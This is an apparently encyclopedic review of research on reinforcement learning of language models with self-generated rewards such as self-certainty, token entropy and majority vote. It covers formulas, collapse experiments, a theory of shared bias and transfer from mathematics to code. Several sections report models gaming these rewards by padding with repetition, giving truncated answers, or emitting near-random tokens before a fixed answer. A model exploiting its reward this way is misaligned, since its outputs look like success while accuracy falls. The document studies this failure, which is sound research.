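# Transfer to other domains of degenerate behavior that language models learn from self-generated rewards

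## Self-generated rewards and the behavior they can produce

A self-generated reward, also called an intrinsic reward or internal feedback, is a training signal that depends only on a language model's own outputs or probabilities. Several research groups took up the idea in 2025, mostly for competition mathematics, because known answers and program tests are expensive to produce and for some tasks nobody can supply them. Accuracy usually rises at first, but longer training often ends in degenerate behavior, where the model gives wrong answers with high confidence, gives the same answer over and over, or answers with hardly any reasoning. It is less clear whether this behavior also appears on other kinds of problems, for example in code after training on mathematics, and what that would reveal about what the model has learned.

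### Reinforcement learning on sampled answers

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, so repeated runs of the same question can give different responses. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by scoring each response with a program and updating the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In the usual control condition, the score is a verified reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches a known correct answer or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

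Many of the experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others drawn for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the update pushes up the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage, and pushes down every token in a response with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change. Many runs also add a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the model in training and the original model. Nothing in the formula depends on where the scores come from. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, simply put a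 confidence score where the verified reward had been and left the rest of the algorithm alone.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of maintaining the pressure toward more confident responses even after all the responses have become confident. If eight confidence scores differ only in the third decimal place, their standard deviation is also tiny, so dividing by it makes the differences as large as those between widely spread scores.

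### The reward formulas

Let a response have $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and let $p_t(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, given the prompt and everything written so far. A certainty reward is a self-generated reward that grows with the model's confidence in the tokens it produces. The one that Zhao and colleagues used, self-certainty, is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution $U$ and the model's own:

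$$r_{\text{self-certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_t(v)\bigr)$$

It is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the probability gathers on a few of them. The token-entropy reward measures nearly the same thing from the other end, as the negative of the average entropy:

$$r_{\text{token entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

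Its highest possible value is zero, which a response reaches when the model is certain of every token. Sequence probability looks only at the tokens that actually came out:

$$r_{\text{probability}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$$

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists these formulas together with a variant, the sequence's log probability divided by its length, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$. This variant has the slightly confusing name "trajectory-level entropy".

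The majority-vote reward ignores token probabilities. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each response and finds the commonest one:

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a]\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

"Majority" is used loosely here. As Zhao and colleagues point out in a footnote, the rule picks the plurality answer, which may appear in far fewer than half the samples.

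### When the majority is wrong

For example, a model might sample eight answers to the question of how many positive divisors 60 has. The correct answer is 12, but five samples miss a pair of divisors and answer 10, two answer 12, and one answers 16. Majority voting gives the five samples that answered 10 a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each answer of 10 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29. A verified reward would have given the two correct samples +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. The majority-vote update therefore lowers the probability of the correct answer, and it penalizes each correct sample as much as the sample that answered 16.

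Suppose that a few updates later seven of the eight samples answer 10 and one still answers 12. The correct sample now gets an advantage of −2.65, twice the earlier penalty. Once all eight answer 10, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and this problem no longer contributes to the reward-driven part of the update.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in general terms, in which a wrong but popular answer earns the reward, gains a larger share of the vote, and wins the next vote by a larger margin. The share of questions with a wrong majority also rises sharply with the difficulty of the benchmark, so the loop should be most common on the problems where a training signal would be most useful. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct,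 a small model from Alibaba, on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Nearly all the majority answers were wrong from the start, and accuracy fell to zero as the share of samples that gave the most common answer climbed toward one.

### Accuracy rises and then falls

He et al. compared five self-generated rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. By default, they used no KL penalty and trained on 64 problems per step, with eight samples per problem, so one pass through the data took roughly 270 steps. They tested accuracy on three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), averaging over 32 samples per problem.

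Training on the majority-vote reward at first matched or beat training on verified answers. Later, agreement among the samples kept rising while test accuracy fell and the reward matched the truth less often. "Collapse" here means this phase, in which the self-generated reward stays high or rises while accuracy falls. He and colleagues also use a much stricter marker when they compare models, the step at which fewer than 1% of samples receive the correct reward.

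He et al. then tried to prevent collapse by tuning the training settings. The majority-vote run collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole pass through the data with eight or fewer. They suggest that a larger vote, though more reliable, also pushes the model more strongly toward whichever answer is most common. Splitting each batch into very small pieces and updating on each one led to collapse within 20 steps. When they combined every setting that had helped, the run still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

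The five rewards led to different failures. Under sequence probability, the responses became very short because each added token lowers the score. If each token has probability 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a fifty-token response scores 0.005, regardless of content. Under token entropy and the length-normalized logarithm, the model filled its responses with repetition. Both rewards are averages over tokens, and a repeated phrase is easy to predict, so each repetition raises the model's average certainty. Under self-certainty and majority vote, the model lost accuracy slowly and did not collapse within one pass.

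Self-certainty looks almost harmless in that comparison, because changing the number of samples hardly affected it, but it also brought little improvement. Other groups saw it fail. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained several base models on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty and both entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose until about step 20 and then declined, eventually falling below its starting level. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math, which had heavy prior training in mathematics and kept improving throughout the run.

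Their breakdown of one run also suggests that that run's early gain came from better formatting and its later fall from worse mathematics. On MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, the number of responses from Qwen2.5-3B that were both correct and in the required format rose from 260 to 288 in 20 steps, then fell to 261 by step 40. Over the same steps, the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289 to 261. (The paper's text gives 235 for the last figure, but its categories add up to 261.)

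Step counts are hard to compare between studies because the number of problems and samples per step differs. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by majority vote on the DAPO problems and saw accuracy peak between steps 400 and 600. The same starting model can also give different results in different experiments. He and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned on long worked solutions, with the majority-vote reward on DAPO-17k, and the reward remained correct for more than 80% of samples throughout. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained the same model on programming problems with four certainty rewards and got severe degradation within 100 steps. Reward, subject and settings all differ between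 the two experiments, so the contrast cannot be attributed to any one of them.

The rewards all cause sharpening, the concentration of probability on outputs that the model already favored. He and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training with the majority-vote reward ends with all the probability on the answer that was most probable at the start.

### Three degenerate behaviors and their measures

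**Truncated reasoning** means that a model does much less intermediate work before answering than it did before training, which makes its answers less accurate. The obvious measure is response length. In the code experiments of Jin and colleagues, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, depending on the reward. In a control run on verified rewards, it stayed at about 5,300.

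A shorter response may just be better organized, and Zhang and colleagues credit part of the early gain to responses that now finish inside the token limit. A long response may be padded, as in the runs that ended in repetition. Because length alone can mislead, several studies also count words that tend to accompany reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tracked connectives such as "but", "wait" and "because". Under self-certainty training, their frequency in the responses of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. Jin and colleagues tracked a similar density, which fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3 (11.4 in the control run), and a repetition ratio, which rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. Self-certainty does not always shorten responses; Zhao and colleagues found that it made those of Qwen2.5-3B considerably longer during training on mathematics.

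**Answer homogenization** is a loss of variety in answers. It can happen among the samples for a single prompt, where the natural measures are the number of distinct answers and the share of samples that give the most common answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, count a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the samples that contain an answer give the same one.

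A less direct measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. With $n$ samples in hand, $c$ of them correct, the standard estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In the divisor example, with two correct samples out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.79. Once all eight samples give 10, both are zero. If they had all given the correct answer, 12, both would be one. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k closes in both cases, so a narrowing gap is a sign of homogenization even when average accuracy looks healthy. Pass@1 and pass@k can also move in opposite directions. When Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to majority-vote training, pass@32 went up and pass@1 went down.

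In the extreme, homogenization extends across different prompts. After collapse, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained produced a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. They observe that this is an optimal solution for the majority-vote reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority. Unanimous correct answers would receive the same reward, but a fixed answer may be easier to reach than learning to solve the problems. Because the random tokens have high entropy, a certainty reward would have scored those responses badly, and measuring token confidence alone would have missed the uniformity of the answers. Detecting this form of homogenization requires counting the distinct final answers across a whole test set.

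**Overconfidence** is confidence higher than the rate at which the model is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, needs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. One sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right, the error is 0.3. The absolute value hides the direction, so a claim of overconfidence also needs the signed difference.

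Much of the literature uses "overconfident" more loosely. Zhang and colleagues apply it to a model that reasons shallowly and concludes too early, which is closer to truncated reasoning. Jin and colleagues report that self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, but self-certainty is not a probability and has no corresponding accuracy to compare it with. Their more informative test checked whether correct programs still get higher certainty than incorrect ones. After self-certainty training, scores had risen for both groups and the gap between them had narrowed. This test measures how well confidence separates right from wrong, and a model can do that poorly while being well calibrated on average, or do it well while being poorly calibrated.

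### How new is a new domain?

Papers use "out of distribution" and "out of domain" for quite different distances from the training data. The shortest distance is to new problems of the same kind, and behavior that carries over to them has hardly left the training domain. He and colleagues use "out of distribution" for two MATH500 problems that a model had not seen while it trained on other problems from the same collection. Shafayat and colleagues use it for AIME and AMC competition problems after training on similar competition problems.

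A new subject with the same answer format is further from the training domain. An example is a physics question whose answer, like those of the mathematics problems, is a single number that a program can extract and compare. A majority vote would work there without modification. The furthest grade is a new kind of task. Zhao and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on LiveCodeBench, where the model has to write whole programs, and on AlpacaEval, where it follows open-ended instructions. Two programs can do the same thing and share hardly a line, so there is no simple way to take a vote on them, and "the same answer every time" has no obvious counterpart. Some benchmarks fall between these two grades, such as CRUXEval-O, which Zhao and colleagues also count as out of domain. It asks for the output of a short program, so the subject is code, but the answer is short and easy to compare.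 Below, "held-out domain" excludes new problems of the trained kind.

### Three candidate explanations

When a model that has become degenerate on its training problems is tested on a held-out domain, there are three possible accounts of what training did to it. He et al. distinguish the first two, which they call localized overfitting and systematic policy shift, and suspect that the size of the training set determines which of the two occurs.

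Local overfitting changes behavior only on the training prompts and prompts much like them. A general shift changes behavior on most prompts because training alters parameters that most prompts share, but the model does not select that behavior for its effect on the reward. A model with a reward-directed disposition has learned a tendency to do whatever raises the reward, so its behavior would take a different form wherever a different form raises the reward.

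## Theory: how a change learned on some prompts can spread to others

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update computed from its answers to one question also changes its answers to others. The main theorem about self-generated rewards covers only a single question during training. Two analyses from October 2026 include the effect on other questions.

### Sharpening on a single problem

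He and colleagues start from the majority-vote reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, which here measures distance from the model as it stood just before the update. Let $p$ be the probability that a response ends in the current majority answer. If training held the reward fixed and ran until it reached the best balance between reward and penalty, the new probability would be

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

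The exponential comes from the standard result that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Only the majority answer earns the reward $r = 1$, so its odds grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64% after one update, then to 83%, 93% and 97%. An actual gradient step produces only part of that increase.

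The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update makes some minimum amount of progress. Under these assumptions, $p$ converges to one geometrically, meaning that the remaining probability $1-p$ eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor or better at each step. That factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$ if every update is completed in full, and closer to one otherwise.

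In the limit, the model gives only the majority answer, but the responses that lead to that answer keep their original relative probabilities. If a long derivation was originally twice as probable as a short guess at the same answer, it remains twice as probable. The theorem therefore explains why samples for one prompt converge on the same answer, but truncated reasoning must come from something the theorem omits.

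The single-problem picture holds up well when training uses only one problem. He et al. trained on four MATH500 problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step to make the vote reliable. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to over 98% after 50 steps. In a second experiment, they trained on 25 problems, again one at a time, with the length-normalized log probability as the reward. The greedy answer, which the model gives when it always takes the most probable next token, switched between right and wrong on only three of the 25 problems. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in its initial answer.

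They also sketch a similar argument for the probability and entropy rewards, but not for self-certainty. The argument assumes that a more probable response always earns a higher reward, which can be false for rewards averaged over tokens when responses differ in length. For example, ten tokens at probability 0.9 each are together more probable than 200 tokens at 0.99 each, but the longer response has the higher average. Training that ends in repetition exploits this mismatch.

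### When the majority does not stay fixed

The theorem that a problem's majority answer stays fixed during training holds if every update comes from that problem. With enough samples, the majority answer is the most probable one, and these updates only raise its probability, so it stays the most probable. But in a run on thousands of problems, nearly all updates come from other problems, and the theorem does not rule out that those updates lower the answer's probability.

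There is good evidence that changes learned on some problems spread to others, sometimes to the model's benefit. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, a majority vote among 1,024 samples gave the right answer 50.8% of the time. If training had only shifted the model's answers to each problem toward the initial majority answer, average accuracy could not have passed that figure, but it reached 68.1%. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, which Zhang et al. found behind an early gain of their own, but a format learned on one problem and used on another is also a change that spreads between problems.

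Collapse breaks the assumption in the other direction. If a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem, that answer must differ from its initial majority answer on most of them. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained by majority vote answers 0 to both a question about a sucrose solution and another about a spinning wheel, right after deriving the correct result for each. Before training, 0 was very unlikely to have been its most common answer to both questions.

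### Training on some problems and testing on others

He and colleagues also ran three experiments on spread. In the first, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of six MATH500 problems for 100 epochs, again with the length-normalized log probability as the reward. They chose problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. The greedy answers to two problems absent from training both went from wrong to right, even though training was reinforcing wrong answers on the six.

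The choice of test problems explains much of this. The same two problems appear in the 25-problem experiment, where training on them directly also changed their greedy answers from wrong to right, because their highest-reward samples were usually correct. The sharpening itself apparently spread from the six problems, and it happened to help on these two. It should do harm on a problem where the most confident samples are wrong. The experiment also lacks a control with random rewards, which are known to improve some base models.

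In the second experiment, He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k, each by majority vote for 600 steps of 32 problems. Runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. On 32 problems, the samples quickly became unanimous, and accuracy on the training problems stayed high.

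He and colleagues attribute the stability to local overfitting and the collapse to a general shift. They cite the KL divergence from the original model, which reached only 0.057 when training on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. But they averaged it over the training prompts, and the two explanations differ in what happens on other prompts, so this measurement can't show which is right. How often each problem was repeated also varied with the number of problems, from 600 times with 32 problems to once or twice with 16,384.

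For the third experiment, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer won the vote with more than 40% of the samples. During training on these problems, only one or two votes per step matched the true answer at a few early steps, and none did after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. They again attribute this to local overfitting, which would explain why accuracy didn't fall but not why it rose. The model never trained on those competition problems, so the gain must come from a general change other than learning the wrong answers.

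### Wrong votes in a large batch

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines how training on wrong answers can avoid harming performance on other problems, or even improve it. The paper measures how much each prompt contributes to its own change. Each update adds up the gradients of all the prompts in a batch, where a prompt's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the parameters. With 64 to 128 prompts per batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in that prompt's output on two Qwen3 models, and 0.83% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The rest of the change came from the other prompts.

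A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself. Among the 76 prompts with a wrong majority in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-vote update still raised the expected verified reward on 82%, according to a first-order estimate. What matters is whether the errors from many prompts point the same way. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $B$ prompts have a wrong majority. Let $s_g$ be the typical length of a prompt's gradient under verified rewards and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between two such gradients (0 for no shared direction, 1 for identical directions), and let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the same quantities for the errors. Relative to the verified update, the length of the misdirected part is

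$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}}$$

This example assumes that 30% of votes are wrong, lengths are equal and $\rho_g = 0.02$. If the errors have no shared direction, $R$ is 0.22 for a batch of 256 prompts and 0.08 for a batch of 2,560. If their alignment is 0.045, $R$ is about 0.47 for the smaller batch and 0.45 for the larger one, so increasing the batch size barely reduces it.

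On Qwen3-4B-Base, the verified gradients aligned at about 0.022 for prompts whose majority answer was correct and 0.007 for prompts whose majority answer was wrong. The majority-vote errors aligned at 0.0004 or less, no more than the gradients of a random reward. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the verified labels at random, the update kept its direction. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, destroyed that direction. Updates from rewards that favor one kind of response on every prompt, including confident responses, also fell measurably short of the verified update. This suggests that certainty rewards carry more risk of a shared error than majority votes do.

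The result only partly fits the 32 wrong-majority problems. Those batches contained almost no correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones, and Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when training repeats the same prompts until their errors add up. Wilson and colleagues also measured alignment in the starting model and at steps 10 and 20, far earlier than the collapses that He and colleagues usually saw. These measurements don't show how errors that start out unrelated could later come to share a direction.

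### A shared direction

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes an explanation using a model simple enough to solve. It begins with one problem that has two possible answers, $+$ and $-$. The probability of $+$ is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit. The two answers are equally likely at $z=0$, while $+$ is nearly certain when $z$ is large and positive, and $-$ when it is large and negative. The learner draws three answers and rewards those that match the majority.

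The average push on $z$ from one such update is the drift

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

For the simplest policy-gradient method, the formula comes from averaging over the possible groups of three answers. Three $+$ answers occur with probability $p^3$ and raise $z$ by $1-p$, while three $-$ answers occur with probability $(1-p)^3$ and lower it by $p$. The contributions of two-to-one splits cancel on average, leaving $p^3(1-p) - (1-p)^3p$, which simplifies to the formula. Under GRPO, unanimous groups contribute nothing and the drift comes entirely from the splits, but with three samples it follows the same curve multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. In both cases the drift is positive when $+$ is more likely and negative when $-$ is, so a problem on its own sharpens toward its current majority, in agreement with He and colleagues.

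The drift is strongest at intermediate confidence. It rises from zero at $z=0$ to a maximum of $F^* = 1/(6\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.096$ at $z^* = \ln(2+\sqrt{3}) \approx 1.32$, where $p$ is about 0.79, and then falls toward zero as $p$ approaches 1. Below this peak, the drift on a problem gets stronger as the problem moves toward its answer.

Ding then takes $N$ problems and gives each one the logit

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

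Here $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, while $v$ is a parameter that moves all the answers the same way, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preferred number, a bias toward short answers, or a habit of formatting. The average motion of each logit, for a learning rate $\eta$, is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

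where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all problems. The first term is local sharpening. It carries a factor $1/N$ because training reaches any given problem less often when there are more of them. The second is the shared mode, which collects the push from every problem and doesn't weaken as $N$ grows.

If half the problems lean to $+$ and half lean equally far to $-$, the pushes on $v$ cancel and there is no shared change. But a small chance shift can upset this balance. For example, two problems at $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ have drifts of $+0.058$ and $-0.058$. A chance shift of $+0.1$ moves them to $0.6$ and $-0.4$, and their drifts become $+0.067$ and $-0.047$. The average drift is now positive, so $v$ moves further in the direction of the shift and the imbalance grows. This can happen without any part of the model representing the reward.

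The effect reverses on problems where the model is already confident. At $+2$ and $-2$, the same shift produces drifts of $+0.076$ and $-0.084$, and their average pushes $v$ back. A shared bias can therefore grow only while enough problems remain undecided, with $p$ roughly between 0.21 and 0.79.

### The critical number of problems

Local sharpening carries each problem out of this range, so the outcome depends on which process is faster. Suppose that all the problems start at a distance $a$ from zero, and call the shared shift $w$. The distance grows at the rate $(\eta/N)F(a)$, and the logarithm of $w$ grows at the rate $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)$. Dividing the second by the first eliminates time:

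$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Integrating from the starting confidence to the peak gives a total growth in $\ln w$ of $\lambda^2 N \ln[F^*/F(a)]$. If random sampling noise starts the shift at size $\delta$, it becomes large enough to flip answers when this growth reaches about $\ln(1/\delta)$. The critical number of problems is then

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

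Above $N_c$ every problem ends with the same answer. With $\delta = 0.01$ the numerator is 4.61, and the formula gives:

| Coupling $\lambda$ | Initial logit $a$ | Initial probability of the favored answer | $F(a)$ | $\ln[F^*/F(a)]$ | Critical number $N_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.0576 | 0.514 | about 224 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.0576 | 0.514 | about 896 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.0909 | 0.057 | about 2,000 |

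Halving the coupling quadruples the threshold. Raising the initial confidence from 62% to 73% raises the threshold about ninefold, because the problems start closer to the peak and leave the undecided range sooner. Adding problems causes collapse because each one then stays undecided for longer, which gives the shared shift more time to grow.

The threshold in the first row falls between the 128 problems that were safe for He and colleagues and the 512 that were not. This doesn't confirm the theory, because nobody has measured $\lambda$ or $a$ for their model, and other plausible values would give thresholds of 60 or 6,000.

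Ding's simulations, which include the random sampling that the equations average out, support the form of the law better than its absolute numbers. At the start, the majority answer is correct on 80% of the problems. In collapsing runs, the majority-vote reward rises to 0.999 while accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level for two answers. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, the fitted threshold is 536 problems, compared with 896 in the table. The formula leaves out a constant, and the size of the initial noise isn't known in advance. But the scaling is close to the prediction. As $\lambda$ rises from 0.035 to 0.28, the threshold falls from 5,750 problems to 60, in proportion to $\lambda^{-2.2}$. When all the problems started beyond the peak, none of the answers changed, even with ten times as much training.

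Larger votes raised the threshold in the simulations, from about 550 problems with three samples each to 1,557 with sixteen under GRPO. He et al. found that their language model collapsed sooner with larger votes. Both findings may be right, since the threshold is the size at which collapse sets in and He et al. measured the time it takes, but their result doesn't support the theory on this point.

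The theory also allows a change to spread without pulling problems toward a common answer. Sharpening the model's answer to one problem can make it more confident in its separate answers to the others, which Ding calls prediction-aligned coupling. This resembles what He and colleagues found on their two test problems. It protects against collapse because it moves all the problems out of the undecided range sooner. If it is strong enough relative to the shared coupling, collapse doesn't occur, however many problems there are.

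### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding tested the mechanism in a real network by training a small two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Brief training with correct labels brought it to between 82% and 92% accuracy. After that it learned from majority votes alone. The ordinary version of the network often collapsed to one answer, and this happened more often when there were more training problems or when the starting model was less confident.

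A second version of the network computed one output for the digits as given and another with the two halves swapped, then subtracted one from the other. The subtraction cancels anything that shifts both outputs equally, so it removes the shared direction. None of the 168 runs of this version collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable bias to the output. With a weak bias, 132 of 168 runs collapsed. When the bias was at least as strong as the network's response to its own training problems, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

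The second step is more convincing because the added bias left the protective coupling almost unchanged, so the return of collapse is hard to attribute to anything else. In the first step, swapping and subtracting also strengthened the protective coupling, so the comparison between the two versions mixes two changes.

The theory did much worse at forecasting what would happen to a particular network. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before the majority-vote training and fed them into the simulation. It correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse in 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation ranked runs well by their risk of collapse, but it put the average probability of collapse at 46% when the actual rate was 71%. One network's initial confidence was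 so high that the theory predicted essentially no growth of a shared bias, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The forecasts were wrong partly because the theory holds the couplings fixed, while training changes them. In one network, most of the protective coupling disappeared within the first pass through the data.

As a remedy, Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across the batch. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs collapsed to a single answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned another rule, unrelated to the sums, that split the inputs evenly. A shared direction can therefore ruin a model's accuracy even when the variety of its answers looks normal.

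Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to such an intervention in a language model in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They argue that the vote directly reinforces the tokens of popular answers regardless of the question, so they blocked updates from the answer tokens and trained only on the reasoning and formatting. On three models trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, this prevented the collapse they saw with ordinary majority voting. However, they also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the samples, so blocking the answer tokens may not account for the whole effect.

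### From related problems to a held-out domain

Each of these results concerns a single family of problems. Wilson and colleagues used mathematics throughout, and He and colleagues trained and tested on competition-style mathematics. Ding tested on new sets of six digits, but the comparison was the same as in training. Ding lacked the computing power to test a pretrained language model and names such a test as the most important next step. The experiments show that self-rewarded training on some problems changes the answers to related ones, and that a shared direction can cause collapse in a small network.

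Applying this to code after training on mathematics is an extrapolation, but Ding's equation would extend easily. A held-out problem would have its own starting logit $u_h$ and coupling $\lambda_h$, and training would shift the logit by $\lambda_h v$. If a collapsed run had moved the trained problems' logits by 3 and the held-out problem had a quarter of their coupling, its logit would move by 0.75, enough to flip an answer at $-0.5$ but not one at $-2$. Whether the change transfers depends on $\lambda_h$ and on what $v$ represents. A bias toward the number 0 could affect a physics question with a numerical answer, but it is not obvious how it would affect a program. A bias toward short responses, or toward high confidence in each token, could affect almost any task.

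Researchers could measure such a coupling by comparing gradients on prompts from the two domains, as Wilson and colleagues did within mathematics. The closest observation so far comes from training on verified rewards. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B's uncertainty about the tokens of the prompts themselves. During training, this uncertainty fell on AIME 2024 problems and, by a smaller amount, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. So a change in confidence can spread from one domain to another, with a weaker effect in the second. However, the reward in this case came from outside the model, and uncertainty about the prompts doesn't show whether the model's answers got worse.

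## Benchmark scores on held-out domains before collapse

Two research groups trained models on mathematics with self-generated rewards and then tested them on code, general questions and instruction following. Most scores went up. But the models had not yet collapsed and had little degenerate behavior, so the results mainly show what transfers from the useful early phase of training and can't show whether the degenerate behavior of the later phase transfers too.

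### Code after training on mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty as the reward for 58 steps of 128 problems, about one pass through the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. For comparison, they trained the same model with verified rewards and with majority votes. They tested the models on the code benchmarks LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O; on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects; and on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses to open-ended instructions with reference responses. The scores are percentages of correct answers or, for AlpacaEval, of comparisons won.

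| Reward | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 37.7 | 3.7 |
| Verified | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 40.3 | 6.9 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 39.8 | 6.2 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 | 7.1 |

Rewarding self-certainty led to the best code scores, but verified rewards led to higher mathematics scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty generalizes better because it scores the whole response, while a verified reward depends only on the final answer.

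Not every model showed this advantage. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same with either reward (19.0% with self-certainty, 20.0% with verified rewards), as did Qwen2.5-14B (30.0% and 29.6%). With either reward, OLMo-2-7B finished training slightly below its starting score of 23.8% on CRUXEval-O.

The 3B result also depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues repeated the self-certainty run with other penalties:

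| KL penalty | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8 | 8.1 | 39.0 | 35.9 |
| 0.0001 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 36.4 | 35.4 |
| 0.005 (main result) | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 37.9 |
| 0.01 | 61.8 | 13.0 | 39.4 | 37.1 |

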